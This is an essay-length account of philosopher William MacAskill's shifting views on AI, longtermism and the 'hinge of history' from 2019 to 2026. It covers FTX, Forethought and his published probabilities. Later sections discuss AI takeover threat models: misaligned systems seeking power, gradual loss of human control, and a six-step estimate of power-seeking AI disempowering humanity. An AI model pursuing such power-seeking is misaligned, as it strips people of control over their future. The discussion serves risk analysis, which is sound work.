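# William MacAskill's changing views on AI and the long-term future, 2019 to 2026

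## MacAskill's career and the ideas behind longtermism

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher who helped start effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to help others as much as they can. He was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024 and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a small nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very rapid progress in artificial intelligence. His best-known book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues for longtermism, the view that making the very long-run future go well is a key moral priority.

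In 2019 and 2020, MacAskill argued that we probably do not live at the most influential time in history, and he thought a sudden, AI-driven transformation of the world unlikely. By 2025 he was working on how to prepare for such a transformation.

### The ideas

Longtermism starts from the premise that when a harm or benefit occurs makes no difference to how much it matters. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare saving one person from torture in ten years with saving two people from torture in a hundred years. They think that, all else being equal, you should save the two. If the future may also hold a great many people, and we can do something for them, then we have a reason to give the far future more attention than it now gets.

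Strong longtermism, which Greaves and colleagues also defend, is the bolder claim that the effects of our actions on the far future often matter more than anything else about them. The argument is largely arithmetic. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. An asteroid deflection system that costs $20 billion and halves the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million, would then save an expected 50 million lives (one two-millionth of 100 trillion), at $400 each. Greaves and her co-authors estimate that the best short-term charities for humans save about four lives per £10,000.

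They grant that nobody can foresee the effects of most actions centuries out, which is the obvious objection to their view. But they argue that we can predict some effects by knowing which states of the world last, without forecasting the distant future in any detail. They compare the world to a windy putting green, where the ball rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is such a hole, so we can predictably affect the far future by making extinction less likely.

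That reply seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. The asteroid numbers are based on a published estimate. For AI, Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could cut the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 0.001%, which would make a £10,000 donation as good as saving 10,000 lives. The 0.001% is an assumption, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against.

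An existential risk is the risk of an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. An asteroid that kills everyone is the plainest example, but the event need not kill anyone. Value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future for an extremely long time and can hardly be changed, could do comparable damage if the values were bad. For example, a dictator could hand the police and the courts to AI systems built to uphold the regime's founding doctrine. Human dictators die and their successors drift from the doctrine, but the AI systems could go on enforcing it because their owners can keep copying the software to new machines.

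Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, so that one system could do the job of an accountant, a chemist or a programmer. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability once AI can do AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the mechanism on Forethought's home page (*How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*). AI systems design and run the experiments that produce better AI systems, which then do the same work faster, and the loop could keep accelerating without additional chips. Eth and Davidson consider two things that could slow this process, the months it takes to train a new system and the computing power that experiments use, and think both have workarounds.

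Whether one believes in such an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how one forecasts. The case for it relies on the inside view, a forecast from a detailed model of the thing in question. The outside view is a forecast from base rates and long-run trends. To predict when a builder will finish a house, for example, one can add up the remaining jobs (the inside view) or check how late the builder's last ten houses were (the outside view). In *Ask Me Anything!*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2019) favoured starting from the outside view and adjusting only a little. Applied to AI, that meant expecting a centuries-long trend of gradual automation to continue.

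### Oxford and the effective altruism organisations

MacAskill studied at Cambridge, Princeton and Oxford, and wrote his doctoral thesis on how to make decisions when you are unsure which moral view is correct. According to his website, he co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, 80,000 Hours in 2011 and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. Giving What We Can asks members to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good. The Centre for Effective Altruism began as a legal umbrella for the other two. His first book, *Doing Good Better*, came out in 2015.

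He then helped set up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where philosophers and economists worked on how to do the most good. MacAskill dates its founding to 2017. According to the institute's own history, it was founded in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research was separate from MacAskill's present employer, despite their similar names. According to the *Press* page of his website, he founded it in 2016 to promote academic research on how best to use scarce resources to improve the world. In August 2019 he said it was a sister organisation to the Oxford institute, was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had just taken its first class of research fellows.

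In the 2019 thread, MacAskill said his main project was the book on longtermism, which he planned to research in 2019 and write in 2020. His other projects included papers on strong longtermism, decision theory, and giving votes different weights by age, as well as an introductory website on utilitarianism. The search for a new chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was also taking up what he called a significant chunk of his time, and he complained that his time was still too divided. None of the projects he listed had AI as its main subject.

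*What We Owe the Future* appeared in August 2022. By then he had also taken on another role.

### The Future Fund and FTX

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried over lunch in 2012, before giving a talk about careers in Boston. They discussed "earning to give", which means taking a high-paying job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried went into trading, founded the trading firm Alameda Research and in 2019 set up FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange worth $40 billion on paper by the end of 2021. MacAskill got back in touch in early 2021 to find out whether Bankman-Fried still meant to give the money away, and he said he did.

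In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, MacAskill described his work for Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. From January 2022 he advised it, part-time and unpaid, on hiring, strategy and how to weigh AI against pandemics and nuclear war. He also pushed for the name "Future Fund" because he did not want to tie the philanthropy to a crypto company. The fund launched publicly in February 2022, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report.

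In November 2022 FTX's customers found that they could not withdraw their deposits. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a year later a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud. MacAskill estimated that over a million people lost money. The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, announced that they had resigned and said they were sorry for the position their grantees were in. The bankruptcy institute's summary dates the announcement to 11 November, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported early that morning that it had happened on Thursday, so 10 November is more likely.

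MacAskill responded that month with *A personal statement on FTX*. He wrote that ambition to improve the world "in no way justifies fraud". He also said he had probably been wrong to think people were unlikely to misuse effective altruist ideas to cause harm.

After that, MacAskill said little about FTX in public for well over a year. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) attributed his silence mostly to lawyers. His own advisers also opposed his speaking. He had a blog post ready by March 2023, but Effective Ventures, the charity whose board he sat on, had commissioned an outside investigation, and the investigators feared that his account would taint other witnesses. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what he was thinking from his silence in 2023.

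When MacAskill did talk about FTX, in April 2024, he said he had seen no sign of fraud. The nearest thing to a warning came in September 2022, when he heard that FTX was raising money in the Middle East and asked Nishad Singh, its head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no, and later pleaded guilty to fraud. MacAskill concluded that he had been too trusting, especially of people he took to be on his own side, and that he had badly underestimated how common fraud is. He also came to think that oversight and incentives matter more than spotting bad characters. Greenberg was less sure, and suggested that some personalities might carry five or ten times the usual risk. MacAskill said that was probably true, but that governance was still easier to fix.

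Some people disputed this account. A group of staff had left Alameda in 2018 after a dispute with Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill recalled them describing Bankman-Fried as reckless and a poor manager. One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that *Time* magazine had also reported ethical complaints, made directly to MacAskill. In the same thread, Ryan Carey argued that effective altruism had contributed to the fraud through its people, money, public image and ideas. However, several of those who left Alameda checked MacAskill's summary of the split and told him it was accurate, and some of them had later traded on FTX.

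### Stepping back, and the turn to AI

MacAskill was meanwhile giving up his roles in the movement. In June 2023, in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, he said that he planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures UK and to distance himself from the idea that he was "the face" of effective altruism. He argued that the movement was harmed by outsiders seeing it as a single entity, yet lacked the tight coordination that a single entity would have. He left the board on 21 September 2023, after more than a decade. According to lincolnq (2023), in *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*, he had meant to wait for new trustees, but recruitment was slow and his recusal over FTX kept him out of much of the board's business.

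In the Clearer Thinking interview, MacAskill said he had been uncomfortable as a figurehead in 2022 even before FTX collapsed, above all during the launch of the book. People lobbied him, and he felt pressure to hold some beliefs and not others. For example, he said he could not comfortably wonder aloud whether a given piece of alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) was any good. After the collapse, he found that being a trustee, a Future Fund adviser and an informal spokesman all at once had made each job harder, and he resolved to stay off boards "for a while".

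In that interview he also announced a new research project, which he was then calling "post-AGI governance". He thought advanced AI might put us in a difficult position, as if European nobles in 1500 had had to cope with the next 500 years of technology within a few years. The problems, he thought, would include not only misaligned AI but also new weapons, coups by whoever controls an automated army, and the question of what rights to give digital beings. He said this was worth working on now because investment in AI was growing so fast that the next ten or fifteen years looked unusually likely to bring such rapid change, and because very few people were thinking about how to govern it.

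MacAskill does not appear to have said anywhere that the collapse of FTX caused his turn to AI. The closest he came was to apply a lesson from FTX to AI companies. Some people think the important thing is for the good guys to be in charge of AI development, but after FTX he put more weight on whether the companies face proper oversight and incentives. That lesson affects how he approaches AI but doesn't explain why he chose to work on it. AI was already among the priorities in his 2021 chapter with Greaves and Thornley, and among the causes he advised the Future Fund on before FTX collapsed. Leaving boards plausibly freed up time for research, but that is an inference from the dates.

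### Forethought

The present Forethought began in mid-2024, the year MacAskill's Oxford post ended, and launched publicly in March 2025. Its founders are MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Forethought explained in its launch post that it had built the new team out of the old Forethought Foundation to get operations started, and had kept the name because it considered "like 500 names" and found none it liked better. The continuity is mainly legal and administrative. The foundation promoted academic work on global priorities in general and ran fellowship programmes, which have ended. The new group does its own research on AI.

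The founders wrote that AGI might come soon and that society was not prepared. They wanted to study the problems AI would bring beyond alignment, and how to reach a very good future rather than merely avoid catastrophe. They planned to stay small and to write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, without lobbying policymakers directly. At launch they had enough money to last until about March 2026, from two wealthy donors they did not name, and were looking for another $1–2 million.

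MacAskill calls his own part of this "AGI preparedness", meaning work on the full range of challenges an intelligence explosion would bring. His staff page at Forethought has nineteen entries dated between August 2025 and June 2026. Nine name AI, AGI or the intelligence explosion in their titles, and most of the others are about what would make the future go well. Compared with the 2019 project list, these entries are good evidence of where his time has gone but weak evidence of why. New arguments may have persuaded him, or he may simply have had more free time, and telling which requires looking at what he argued.

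## Why MacAskill doubted that this is the most influential time, and what changed

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time there will ever be. The EA Forum's *Hinge of history* page lists Parfit as having endorsed it, along with Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell.

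In 2019 MacAskill had the impression that many longtermists he knew would put the probability that this century is the most influential at more than 30%. He found this odd, because longtermism is a claim about what matters, while this hypothesis is about where we are in time. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 September 2019, he defended accepting longtermism while doubting the hypothesis. In 2020 he reworked the argument as a paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, which was published in 2022 in a book of essays on Parfit.

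Two views of history would make the hypothesis plausible. On the "time of perils" view, nuclear weapons gave us the power to destroy ourselves before we had the wisdom to handle it, but if we get through the next few centuries, the danger will fall to a low level. On the "value lock-in" view, we will soon invent a technology that makes it possible to lock in values. The best-known version comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk. They describe an intelligence explosion, perhaps lasting only days or weeks, that leaves one machine smarter than all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, would then determine the future.

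### Influentialness, and when to give

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then, instead of investing it. Investing includes putting money in a fund and spending time recruiting more altruists. The measure depends on what is at stake and on how well people understand what they could do about it. For example, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of humanity, but had no way of knowing it, would have lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

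He chose this definition because it bears on whether to give now or later. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than the fund, the fund's share of the economy also grows about sevenfold. Someone who expects civilisation to last for millions of years loses very little by waiting two centuries, so longtermists have a reason to save unless today's opportunities are unusually good. On this view, even if the present is very influential, we should save our money for a later time if that time is more influential and the money can reach it.

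### The base-rate argument

The first argument is that the hypothesis is very unlikely before we look at any evidence. In the post, MacAskill supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected future of a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is 1 in a million. Later centuries have less future left to affect, so he also tried counting only the first tenth of them, which raised the chance to 1 in 100,000.

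The Bayes factor determines how far the evidence should move us from the starting probability of 1 in 100,000. It is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. MacAskill assumed that people living at the real hinge would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and that people in any other century would have a 1% chance of seeing such evidence. He thought 1% was on the low side, because it implies that only one century in the past 10,000 years looked like the hinge to people living in it, and the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars must all have seemed momentous. These assumptions give a Bayes factor of 1/0.01 = 100, which raises the probability to about 1 in 1,000. Raising it to 1 in 10 would take a factor of about 10,000.

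In the paper, MacAskill makes a more demanding version of the argument, asking whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior is 10⁶/10¹⁴, or 1 in 100 million, and we would need a Bayes factor of about 10 million to reach 1 in 10. For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and by a common convention 100 counts as decisive. He wrote that the arguments for lock-in and for the time of perils were informal. They did not rest on data or, for the most part, on trend extrapolation or a well-understood mechanism, and few outside critics had examined them closely. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than he would give one good trial.

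A low prior alone isn't much reason to reject a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you rightly believe the cards are in the order you see. But if they come out in perfect order, two to ace in each suit, there is a rival explanation, that nobody shuffled the deck. Even if you had thought only one deck in a thousand was unshuffled, you should now think this one is about 10⁶⁵ times more likely to be unshuffled than shuffled. MacAskill calls such cases "fishy", and he thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is one of them. Here the rival explanation is that we have reasoned badly. We see the events of our own time more vividly than others, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. He quotes Li Si, a statesman of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one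 moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill accepted that some features of our position should move us a long way from the prior. We live on a single planet and our civilisation is tiny compared with what it could become, so any one person commands an unusually large share of it. He thought the strongest argument that we live at an unusually influential time was the speed of economic and technological growth. Such growth cannot last, because at 2% a year for 10,000 years the economy would reach 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth also means that we work through possible inventions quickly, which makes us more likely to hit on a decisive one, such as advanced AI or a very dangerous weapon. MacAskill argued that if you think it even 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, you should think it at least 10% likely that it falls within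 the 10,000-year period we live in. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives this century a 0.1% chance.

MacAskill answered that fast growth is not a reason to think this century is more influential than others in the next few millennia. He added that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which should make longtermists less influential while the change lasts.

### Disputes over the prior

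Ord objected to the prior in the comments under the post. He agreed that if MacAskill's prior were right, the evidence could not overcome it. But he thought the prior should shrink as we look further into the future, because an event like human extinction can't happen in a later century if it has already happened in an earlier one. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a pivotal event a 1 in 2,002 chance of happening this century. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% on the variant of the rule he liked best.

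MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd results. The first person would have to think it 50% likely that they were the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. If there will only ever be three people and each applies the rule, their chances of being the most influential add up to three quarters, although one of them must be. The results also depend on whether the count starts from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known. He also thought that MacAskill's approach was too strong, since it made extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible. He admitted that his own prior is flawed because it implies that the pivotal event has probably already happened.

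Neither prior is obviously right, but this uncertainty weakens MacAskill's argument more than Ord's. Someone who gives Ord's 5% prior only a one-in-ten chance of being correct starts at about 0.5%, 500 times the prior in MacAskill's post. (Ord granted that the gap narrows if we mix the priors before accounting for the 2,000 centuries without a lock-in.) MacAskill agreed in the thread that, with this kind of uncertainty, his choice of prior would matter little because our position is so distinctive. But in the paper he discussed Ord's proposal only in a footnote, where he called it a red herring.

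Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in November 2020 that the surprising thing is how early we are. If a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, then being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. In his view, anyone who can't accept such a coincidence should doubt that we really are early, and conclude that humanity has a short future or that we live in a simulation. MacAskill replied that our being early had already changed his view enormously. He added that if being early were enough, medieval farmers and hunter-gatherers would have been more influential than we are, and asked in which century an altruist could do more good with a bag of oats. He granted, though, that on a mixture of reasonable priors it is no longer very unlikely that early people are the most influential.

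Another commenter, Greg Lewis, based his objection on MacAskill's own numbers. MacAskill's credence in the hypothesis was between 0.1% and 1%, so considerations such as earliness and growth had already raised it from 1 in 100 million by a factor of at least 100,000. If those informal considerations could raise it that much, Lewis argued, the informal arguments about AI could raise it by another factor of 100. The 1 in 100 million and MacAskill's credence are not strictly comparable, since one is about people and the other about centuries, but this looks like the most damaging of the objections. MacAskill made small changes to the paper in response, and said the complaint was not entirely fair.

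The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned the formulation in MacAskill's paper, which says that we are among the most influential people *and* that an astronomical number of people will follow us. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that if we knew this to be true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction, whereas Parfit's point was that our survival is in doubt. If we say only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, the prior probability that we are among the most influential is the average of 1/*N* over the possible population sizes *N*, measured in millions, and short futures contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy was 1 in a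 million trillion.

MacAskill had partly answered this in a correction he added to the post in March 2020. He noted that anyone who believes in the time of perils, and thinks we have a decent chance of surviving it, must also give substantial credence to the combined claim. That is true, so his formulation is a fair test of Parfit's view. But someone who expects a short future can accept the low prior on the combined claim and still think that we are very influential.

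### Later people know more

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that influentialness has been rising, mainly because knowledge has. He asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 with money to give away. This person believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came from piles of straw, regarded slavery as natural, and had no idea how long humanity might last. We would much rather they had saved the money for us. The same holds, less clearly, for someone in 1970, before scientists had developed the idea of nuclear winter and Parfit had made the ethics of population size a serious field. Knowledge should keep increasing, so people in the future will probably want us to save for them too.

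MacAskill wrote in the post that even in 1990 people were unaware of the risks from AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits with shaping his thinking on the subject, pointed out that Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing had discussed them decades earlier, and MacAskill acknowledged this in a footnote to the paper. Shulman also argued that the first money into a field does far more good than later money. Smallpox eradication, for instance, had far higher returns than the global health projects available today.

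In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalled attending seminars in 2012 and 2013 on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he had found "pie-in-the-sky". He now thinks that early work was enormously influential. If so, a small group who knew very little about how AI would develop did more by starting early than they might have by waiting to learn more.

Mogensen found a further problem in the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count shaping a society's values as direct spending, and it is hard to see why. A rising trend in what direct spending can achieve is also not enough reason to save, because the value of investing may have risen just as fast.

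### The 2025 explanation

In the same interview, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill what he now thought of his old scepticism. MacAskill said that since writing the piece he had been informally checking whether the outside view or the inside view predicted better, and that the inside view had "consistently had the right answer", especially when it came from certain people in his own community. In January and February 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of COVID infections seriously could see that the world was about to change, although that meant expecting something very different from what normally happens. He also mentioned the timing of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI systems as developers scaled them up.

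He gave two further reasons, both about AI, and one was that the evidence had improved. By 2025 AI models did well on tests of machine learning research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In 2020 he had complained that the arguments about AI lacked data and trends. To the extent that this evidence changed his mind, he was applying the standard he had set in the paper, which did not require him to abandon the outside view.

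The other was the growth of investment, which he had already cited in 2024. He now added that AI can grow from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one only once. This partly fills a gap in the growth argument, which had given no reason to single out this century over later ones, because a one-time rise in investment happens in a particular decade. If AI then compressed a century of technological progress into ten years, as MacAskill thought it might, we would pass through the range of possible dangerous inventions much faster than he had assumed in 2020.

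The track record is the weakest part of MacAskill's account. He said he wished he had done the test more formally. He named four successes and no failures, and chose them knowing the outcomes. He also dated the original piece to 2017, which would make the test about two years longer than it was. His examples are largely extrapolations themselves, as he partly acknowledged when he said that inside-view reasoning often means following a more basic trend. They are good evidence for paying attention to exponential curves, but much weaker evidence on questions where there is no curve to follow, such as whether a superintelligent system would lock in anyone's values.

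MacAskill volunteered that superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, did not share many of his new views. A more formal comparison has since become available. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 against 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters did so by more, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

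| AI test | Experts' probability for the result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These results support MacAskill on AI, but not the broader idea that detailed models beat base rates. Both groups, for instance, expected too much improvement in climate technology. The two groups still disagree widely about long-run risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. In a smaller project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters,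 put it at 0.12%.

The claim that AGI may be near, even if MacAskill is right about it, is much weaker than the hinge of history hypothesis. Suppose that in 2019 someone gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century and gave the hypothesis a 1 in 1,000 chance. Becoming certain of AGI could raise the second probability at most fivefold, to 1 in 200, unless they also changed their mind about how decisive AGI would be. MacAskill did change his mind about that to some extent, since he now took an intelligence explosion much more seriously. But an explosion might not settle everything, and the 2019 post lists later moments that could matter more, such as the founding of a world government or the first settlement of other star systems. In his answer to Wiblin, MacAskill called the next five or ten years "a special time", which is a weaker claim than calling them the most influential ever, and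 he did not address the argument that later people will know more.

MacAskill may not need the stronger claim to decide what to do. He had already accepted in the paper that the practical question is how the present compares with later times when we could spend our money. If an intelligence explosion in the 2030s settled who controls the future, savings would have about ten years to grow before it was too late to use them. At 5% a year, they would grow by a factor of 1.6, compared with 17,000 over 200 years. In 2026 he returned to the question of when philanthropists should spend.

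## The probabilities MacAskill has given for AI, extinction and stagnation

Since 2019 MacAskill has given credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, for many of these claims, though he said in 2020 that such numbers "feel quite made up". His credences come mainly from four sources. The first two are his August 2019 question-and-answer thread and a January 2020 podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*. The fullest set is in note 2.22 of What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, where he warned that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out. The latest are in a comment he wrote in late 2025 under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forum post defending a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares against his criticism.

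| Date | Credence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Under 1%, down from about 20% | Existential risk this century, from all causes |
| August 2019 | Under 10% | World GDP doubling within six months because of AI, at some point in the next century |
| January 2020 | About 1% | Existential risk this century, from all causes |
| January 2020 | 0.1% to 1% | This being the most influential century ever, on the outside view alone |
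| January 2020 | Under 10% | The same, after adding inside-view arguments |
| January 2020 | About 10% | Economic growth moving to a faster mode in the next century |
| August 2022 | About 3% | Misaligned AI taking control of civilisation this century |
| August 2022 | 0.1% to 1% | Civilisation ending this century from any cause except AI takeover |
| August 2022 | 35% | Economic growth slowing towards stagnation this century |
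| August 2022 | 30% | Growth speeding up this century, perhaps because of AI |
| August 2022 | 25% | Growth continuing at 2–4% a year |
| August 2022 | 10% | A catastrophe this century that kills billions |
| August 2022 | About 1% | A catastrophe this century that returns the world to preindustrial technology |
| August 2022 | Over 10% | Value lock-in this century |
| August 2022 | Over 80% | Value lock-in at any time, if civilisation lasts until then |
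| Late 2025 | 1% to 10% | Existential risk from AI |
| Late 2025 | 10% to 20% | An intelligence explosion much larger than his best guess |

### From 20% to 1%

MacAskill told Wiblin that he had been deferring to Toby Ord when he gave the 20% figure. When he began the book on longtermism, he decided to assess the arguments himself and arrived at 1%. The fall from 20% to 1% is therefore not evidence that the world had come to look safer.

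MacAskill had several reasons for starting with a low estimate. Judging by the past century, or the past 20 years, he would not put the risk for this century above 0.1%. People also strongly want to survive. If the United States values a life at $10 million, roughly what its agencies assume, then cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $30 trillion to its 300 million people. A government that let the risk rise much higher would be making an enormous mistake, even if it cared only about its living citizens. MacAskill thought governments do make such mistakes, but mostly in wartime, and he attributed 90% of the risk to war. Otherwise, he thought societies were, if anything, too cautious about technology that might kill people.

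He also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated chance of a catastrophe killing more than 95% of people by 2100 was about 0.5%. This is weak support, because Linch, a commenter in the 2019 thread, later reported that one not very informative comment had moved the site's median on a climate catastrophe question from 24% to 10%.

Wiblin thought it massively overconfident to be 99% sure of getting through such a chaotic century, and cited the nuclear build-up as a case where governments had not been careful enough. But he and MacAskill agreed that climate change, disease or nuclear winter would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Wiblin found MacAskill's estimate very plausible if AI was left aside, so their disagreement was about AI.

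### The 2020 case for ranking AI lower

MacAskill had once put a lot of weight on a single argument, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which an extremely powerful agent carries out a human command literally, with disastrous results. By 2020 he thought this argument fitted deep learning badly, because developers start with an incapable system, improve it gradually, and can watch how it behaves and switch it off. Deep learning systems also learn fuzzy concepts, such as what counts as a cat, fairly well without a precise definition. A commenter, ofer, had already answered part of this in 2019, saying that the old argument still seems to apply if deep learning produces systems that are extremely good at pursuing a given objective.

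Other researchers had newer arguments. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, expected people to lose control gradually as slightly misaligned systems gained power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried that a system might end up with goals other than the ones its training rewarded, much as evolution shaped humans to reproduce without making them want as many children as possible. MacAskill complained that Christiano's argument rested on a couple of blog posts, and that a field with so much money should have published a thorough case before expecting anyone to move far from a low base rate. He did not say that either argument was wrong. His complaint about the literature was fair, but the lack of a good write-up is only weak evidence that there is no danger.

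In the 2019 thread he had given two more general reasons. He expected AI systems to stay narrow, because engineers mostly build specialised tools, and a multi-purpose tool such as a Swiss army knife does each job less well. He also expected new technology to be safe by default. As an analogy, he imagined the arms company BAE Systems building a new kind of bomb while critics warned that a bad design would kill everyone in the company. He put the chance of BAE blowing itself up at less than 1%, even if it were racing a competitor. However, BAE's engineers understand how bombs work, and the analogy fails if AI developers can't tell whether a system is safe. MacAskill agreed when Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that the argument covers only the risks that most people care about, such as being killed, and not a slow drift towards worse values.

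Wiblin asked MacAskill how likely it was that AI or some other technology would cost us most of the future's value without killing us. MacAskill thought it somewhat plausible that AI would be the cause, but he agreed when Wiblin suggested that it "doesn't stand out". He still considered AI very important. In 2019 he had called work on it "ultra-important", since society was far too unconcerned about the risk, whether it was 1% or 20%. But without the one argument that had set AI apart, he worried about it alongside war, pandemics and totalitarianism.

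An estimate of AI risk can be split into the chance that transformative AI arrives (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Tobias Baumann split the 2019 figure this way in the comments. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving this century, a total risk below 1% means the chance of catastrophe if it arrives must be below 10%. MacAskill replied that he thought transformative AI very likely would not arrive, and very likely would be safe if it did. He declined to put numbers on either, to avoid anchoring himself.

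### Comparing the 1% with the 3%

The 1% from 2020 covers every cause of existential catastrophe, while the 3% in the 2022 book covers only AI takeover, so the two are not directly comparable. The closest equivalent to the 2020 figure is 3–4%, the sum of the book's 3% for takeover and its 0.1–1% for the end of civilisation. On that reading, MacAskill's estimate at least tripled. AI accounts for the whole increase, since 0.1–1% is also the range he gave in 2020 for all causes together.

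This assumes that the 1% included takeovers that leave people alive, which is unclear. Wiblin had asked about human extinction, MacAskill answered about existential risk, and most of his arguments were about how hard it is to kill everybody. But when Wiblin objected that AI might "take us out of the decision loop" instead of killing us, MacAskill did not say that his figure excluded this. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

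Neither number includes the lock-in of bad human values. In 2020 MacAskill said that AI might matter as much as the battle between fascism and liberalism, but that people wouldn't naturally call that an existential risk. In What We Owe The Future (2022) he gave lock-in its own figure and wrote that bad human values worried him much more than AI takeover. He also avoided the term "existential risk", mainly because he expected even a surviving civilisation to fall far short of what it could achieve. He put the expected value of survival at less than 1% of the best feasible future, whereas Ord thought we had about an even chance of getting close to the best if we avoid a major catastrophe in the next few centuries. MacAskill already held his view in 2020, when he told Wiblin that we would probably achieve "something close to zero" of what was possible.

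### Lifland's critique

Soon after the book came out, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) that MacAskill's probability of AI takeover was far too low and his probability of stagnation far too high. Lifland put takeover this century at 35%, stagnation at 5%, and, barring an earlier catastrophe, transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%.

He reached 35% by multiplying six probabilities, following a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

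- 80% that AI able to plan and to outmatch people at gaining power becomes feasible by 2100
- 85% that there are strong incentives to build it
- 75% that building it safely is much harder than building a version that merely looks good enough to deploy
- 90% that some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage
- 80% that they permanently disempower humanity
- 95% that this is an existential catastrophe

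MacAskill gave no probability for transformative AI in the book. Lifland inferred a figure of about 33% by adding the 30% for faster growth to the 3% for takeover. This estimate is rough because something other than AI might cause the faster growth, and because the book's four growth scenarios already add up to 100%, so a takeover should fall inside one of them.

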